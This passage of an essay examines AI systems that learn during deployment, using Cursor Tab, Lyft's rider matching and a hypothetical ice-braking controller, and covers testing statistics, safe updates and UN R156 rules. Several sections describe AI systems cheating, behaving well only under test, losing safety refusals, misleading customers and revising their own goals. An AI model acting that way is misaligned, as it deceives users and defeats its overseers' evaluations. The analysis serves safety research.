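Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they want, so each attempt to cheat works like a bug report. But users can also accept suggestions that help them little. GitHub, which makes a rival coding assistant, reports in *The road to better completions* that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters programmers keep.

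### Matching drivers and riders

Lyft's system is closer to true learning in service because it updates its estimates while it works. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) explains that Lyft matches waiting riders with available drivers every few seconds, choosing the set of matches with the highest total value. A match's value includes the fare and the trip's effect on the driver's later earnings.

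To calculate this, the system keeps an estimate V(s) of how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. After each match, it updates the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the fare, s′ is the destination, d is the length of the trip, and γ slightly reduces the value of later earnings. Suppose drivers in Oakland at 7 am expect to earn $225, and one of them takes a $45 trip to a place where the expected earnings are $200. Ignoring the small reduction for time, the total is $245, which is $20 more than the Oakland estimate. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises by a tenth of that difference, to $227. If a driver stays idle, the estimate falls. During a New Year's Eve driver shortage in Miami, the estimates rose well above those of the previous week and came back down within days.

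Lyft calculates V(s) as a weighted sum of factors such as location, time and vehicle type. Azagirre and colleagues rejected a deep neural network because they considered it too opaque to update in real time in such an important system.

Lyft tested the system with switchback trials, in which a whole region alternates between the old and new methods. Assigning half the riders to the new system would not have worked, because both halves would have shared the same drivers. In a simplified version of the design, each method runs for one hour of every two-hour pair, in random order, and the order is reversed the following week. The researchers discarded data from around each switch. Most measures took two to three hours to settle, so measuring the full effect required blocks of more than four hours and a longer trial.

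The new method reduced requests without an available driver by 13 percent and cancellations by riders by 3 percent. Lyft estimates that it increased revenue by over $30 million a year. However, the old method didn't consider drivers' future earnings, so the trial measured the combined benefit of looking ahead and learning continuously. A frozen table of expected earnings from the previous month might have provided some of that benefit.

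### From suggestions to braking

These systems have far more feedback than a car on ice, and their mistakes cost less.

| | Cursor Tab | Lyft | Braking on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Over 400 million requests a day | Hundreds of millions of matches a year | About 800 icy km a day for a thousand cars |
| Feedback | Programmer accepts or rejects | Completed trips and fares | Informative mainly when the tyres near their limit |
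| A typical mistake | An unwanted suggestion | A longer wait | A slide into a junction |

If each car drives 40 km a day and 2 percent of driving is icy, as assumed in the figure for ice, one car covers 292 icy km a year. At one serious failure per 100,000 icy km, it would fail about once in 340 years. If its reward combined journey time with a large penalty for crashes, the car would almost never experience the penalty. It would collect a small reward each time it arrived sooner and could learn to approach junctions faster and faster.

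The maker could reward a wide stopping margin or penalise wheel slip, since both can be measured during an ordinary winter. Either would provide much more feedback, but the car might respond by stopping so early that another car hits it from behind. The result would depend heavily on how well the maker chose the substitute measure.

A controller must also try different actions to learn. Cursor Tab's training method lets the model behave partly at random and reinforces what works. A programmer can reject a random code suggestion in a second, but a car can't safely try random braking points at an icy junction. The commercial results therefore support letting a car learn which car park usually has a free space much more strongly than letting it learn how late to brake.

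### When test results expire

Evaluators usually assume that the version they test is the version people will use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when a system keeps learning in service. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. After release, some users with legitimate security work object to its refusals. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it can gradually come to comply more often, even though nobody attacked it and no developer chose the change.

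The network also stores its safety training in the same weights as its other skills, so an assistant that keeps learning could lose its caution in the same way that a car can forget how to drive in summer. Repeating the tests more often doesn't fully solve this, because if the system also learns from the tests, it may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble them.

Behdin and colleagues reply that freezing a policy has its own risks, because a fixed policy gets worse as conditions change and people must then notice and repair it. They recommend monitoring a learning system continuously and keeping a fallback ready. Their argument is strong against the view that a frozen controller stays safe indefinitely, but weaker against scheduled retraining, which also responds to change and keeps a tested version in service.

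The maker could instead test the learning method. Suppose 299 cars start with the same network, learn separately for a winter and then take a full driving test. If none fails, the maker can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of such cars would fail after a similar winter. This would partly answer the Oxford objection, but the result would not cover a harsher winter. If the cars shared what they learned, their results would also not be independent, and the test would be closer to a sample of one than a sample of 299.

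### Goals that change after release

Learning in service could also change what a system tries to achieve. The risk is greatest for software assistants built on language models. Developers can remove training tasks that reward dishonesty or manipulation before release, but an assistant that keeps learning after release trains on whatever work people give it. For example, an assistant rewarded for sales may learn to mislead customers.

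An assistant that reasons about its instructions might also revise its own goals. For example, it could replace several rules with one broad principle that has consequences its developers never intended. It would lose that conclusion at the end of the conversation if it had no lasting memory, but learning in service could let it keep the conclusion and spread it to copies that share its memories or weight updates. This forecast rests partly on analogies with people.

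A network that turns camera images into brake pressure doesn't reason about its goals in this way, so for the car the more immediate danger is a badly chosen reward. Sharing lessons between cars would still be risky, because one car's bad lesson could reach the whole fleet overnight. Lessons are easier to correct when they are stored as notes such as "prefers gentle braking", which an engineer can read and delete, than when they are spread across millions of weights, where nobody can reliably find and remove a single one.

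### Correcting a system that keeps changing

Control engineers don't have to aim a rocket perfectly at launch because they can correct the spacecraft's course on the way to Mars. Similarly, a learning system might not need perfect goals at release if people keep measuring its behaviour and correcting it. This extends Rohin Shah's argument about the car without sensors, which concerns changes in what people want, to changes in the system itself.

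Correction works only if the tests detect the important errors and the developers know which way each correction will push the system. It also has to arrive in time. Suppose each round of retraining removes the whole error found by the latest test, but the test result is one round old. An error of 1 then develops as

1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, …

and never dies out. If each round removes only half the measured error, the sequence is 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125, 0, and it shrinks towards zero. Strong corrections based on old measurements can therefore keep a system swinging from one mistake to the opposite one.

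Unlike rocket engineers, developers can pause the learning to run tests while the car keeps driving with its last approved weights. But feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared, and on ice the first sign of an error may be a crash. Feedback is therefore a good reason to allow gradual, reversible learning between tests, but not to let a car experiment with its braking.

### How much icy driving counts as proof

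Suppose the maker wants to show that serious failures on ice are rarer than one per 100,000 km. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per km, the chance of driving n km without one is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 percent and λ to 1/100,000 gives

n = −ln(0.05) × 100,000 ≈ 300,000 km

So 300,000 icy km without a failure would support the claim with 95 percent confidence. If 2 percent of driving is icy, the cars have to cover 15 million km in all, which takes a thousand cars just over a year at 40 km a day each. Each failure during the test raises the distance required.

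| Failures during the test | Icy distance needed | Total distance if 2% is icy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 km | 15 million km |
| 1 | 474,000 km | 24 million km |
| 2 | 630,000 km | 31 million km |

A controller that averages one failure per million icy km, ten times better than required, still has a 26 percent chance of missing the target by failing at least once in 300,000 km. The roads also have to be representative, because 300,000 km on one frozen test lake would provide little evidence about shaded bridges.

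A substantial update weakens this evidence, because the distance was driven with the old version. If a thousand cars received a new version every five hours, as Composer's users can, each version would cover about 167 km on icy roads. If no failures occurred, that distance could show only that failures were rarer than one per 56 km.

The maker can keep some of the old evidence by finding out where the new version behaves differently. Suppose it differs on only 1 percent of icy kilometres. If those differences are to add no more than one failure per 100,000 icy km overall, the failure rate in the affected situations has to be below one per 1,000 km. Showing this takes 3,000 km of driving in those situations. The cars would have to drive another 300,000 icy km on ordinary roads to cover that distance, but engineers could recreate the situations on a test track.

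The old and new limits then add up to two failures per 100,000 km, with at least 90 percent confidence that both hold. The calculation also assumes that the maker has found every difference. Finding them all is hard with a neural network, because training on icy junctions can change the response to a wet bend.

### Releasing an update safely

In shadow running, the new version receives the car's sensor data and chooses actions while the old version drives. Engineers can compare the two on real winter roads without adding risk. But if the new version would have braked 20 m later, they can't observe whether the car would have stopped in time. Shadow running also provides no new measurements of grip because only the old version acts on the tyres.

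A switchback trial like Lyft's puts the new version in control on alternate days, so both versions drive on similar roads in similar weather. At one serious failure per 100,000 icy km, a fleet of a thousand cars would have a serious failure only about every 125 days, so the trial has to compare more common events, such as wheel slip. The maker should have good evidence that the new version is safe before the trial starts.

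Regression tests check whether an update has damaged older skills. Jackson and colleagues run each version of Composer through a set of tests before release. For the car, the set should cover dry roads and every earlier season, and some of the tests should be kept out of the training data.

The more often new versions are released, the more reliable these tests need to be. Suppose 1 percent of new versions have a serious fault and the tests catch 95 percent of the faulty ones. With two releases a year, a faulty version would reach the road about once in a thousand years. With a release every five hours, it would happen almost once a year.

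A maker can also limit how far learning may move the car's behaviour from the tested version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting such limits and re-evaluating a system whenever it crosses them. Changes have to be measured from the last fully tested version, because if each update could raise the approach speed by 1 percent over the previous one, the speed could double after 70 updates. Limits on behaviour are easier to interpret than limits on weights, because a small change to an important weight can greatly alter braking.

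If an update causes trouble, rollback returns the car to an earlier version, preferably while it is parked. Logs should record which version each car was running, what data that version had learned from and which tests it had passed. Without these logs, engineers might restore the old version and then train the same fault into the next one.

### What the update rules require

Many countries require type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers later changes to the vehicle's software and requires makers to record each update. Zastrow (2021), in a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, describes the regulation's aim as keeping a vehicle's software in line with its type approval.

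A maker needs an approved system for managing updates. According to SecureWorld, the maker has to document whether an update affects any type-approved system and how it will verify that nobody has tampered with the update. If installing an update during a journey could be unsafe, the maker has to ensure that nobody can drive the car until the installation finishes. According to Intecs Solutions' *R156* (2021), the maker also has to inform users and, if an update fails, restore the car's functions. The software company itemis notes that the maker has to assess whether each update requires extending the type approval, even if a workshop installs the update.

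An identification number links the approved functions to their software. The details are still changing. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, would let carmakers seek approvals that distinguish software in cars already on the road from software in new cars.

This process suits scheduled retraining, because each release has a version that the maker can assess and record. A friction estimate that changes within approved software should fit too, since the software stays the same. A braking network that changed on every journey seems much harder to assess. The maker would probably have to persuade the authority to approve the learning method and its limits in advance.

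In the United States, makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, so they generally don't need federal approval for a new software version. The regulator, NHTSA, acts mainly after a safety defect appears, as it did with Waymo's flood recall. This leaves more room for learning in service, but version records are just as important. A recall can cover one software version when every car runs it, but if each car has trained its own network, the maker first has to work out which cars have learned the fault.
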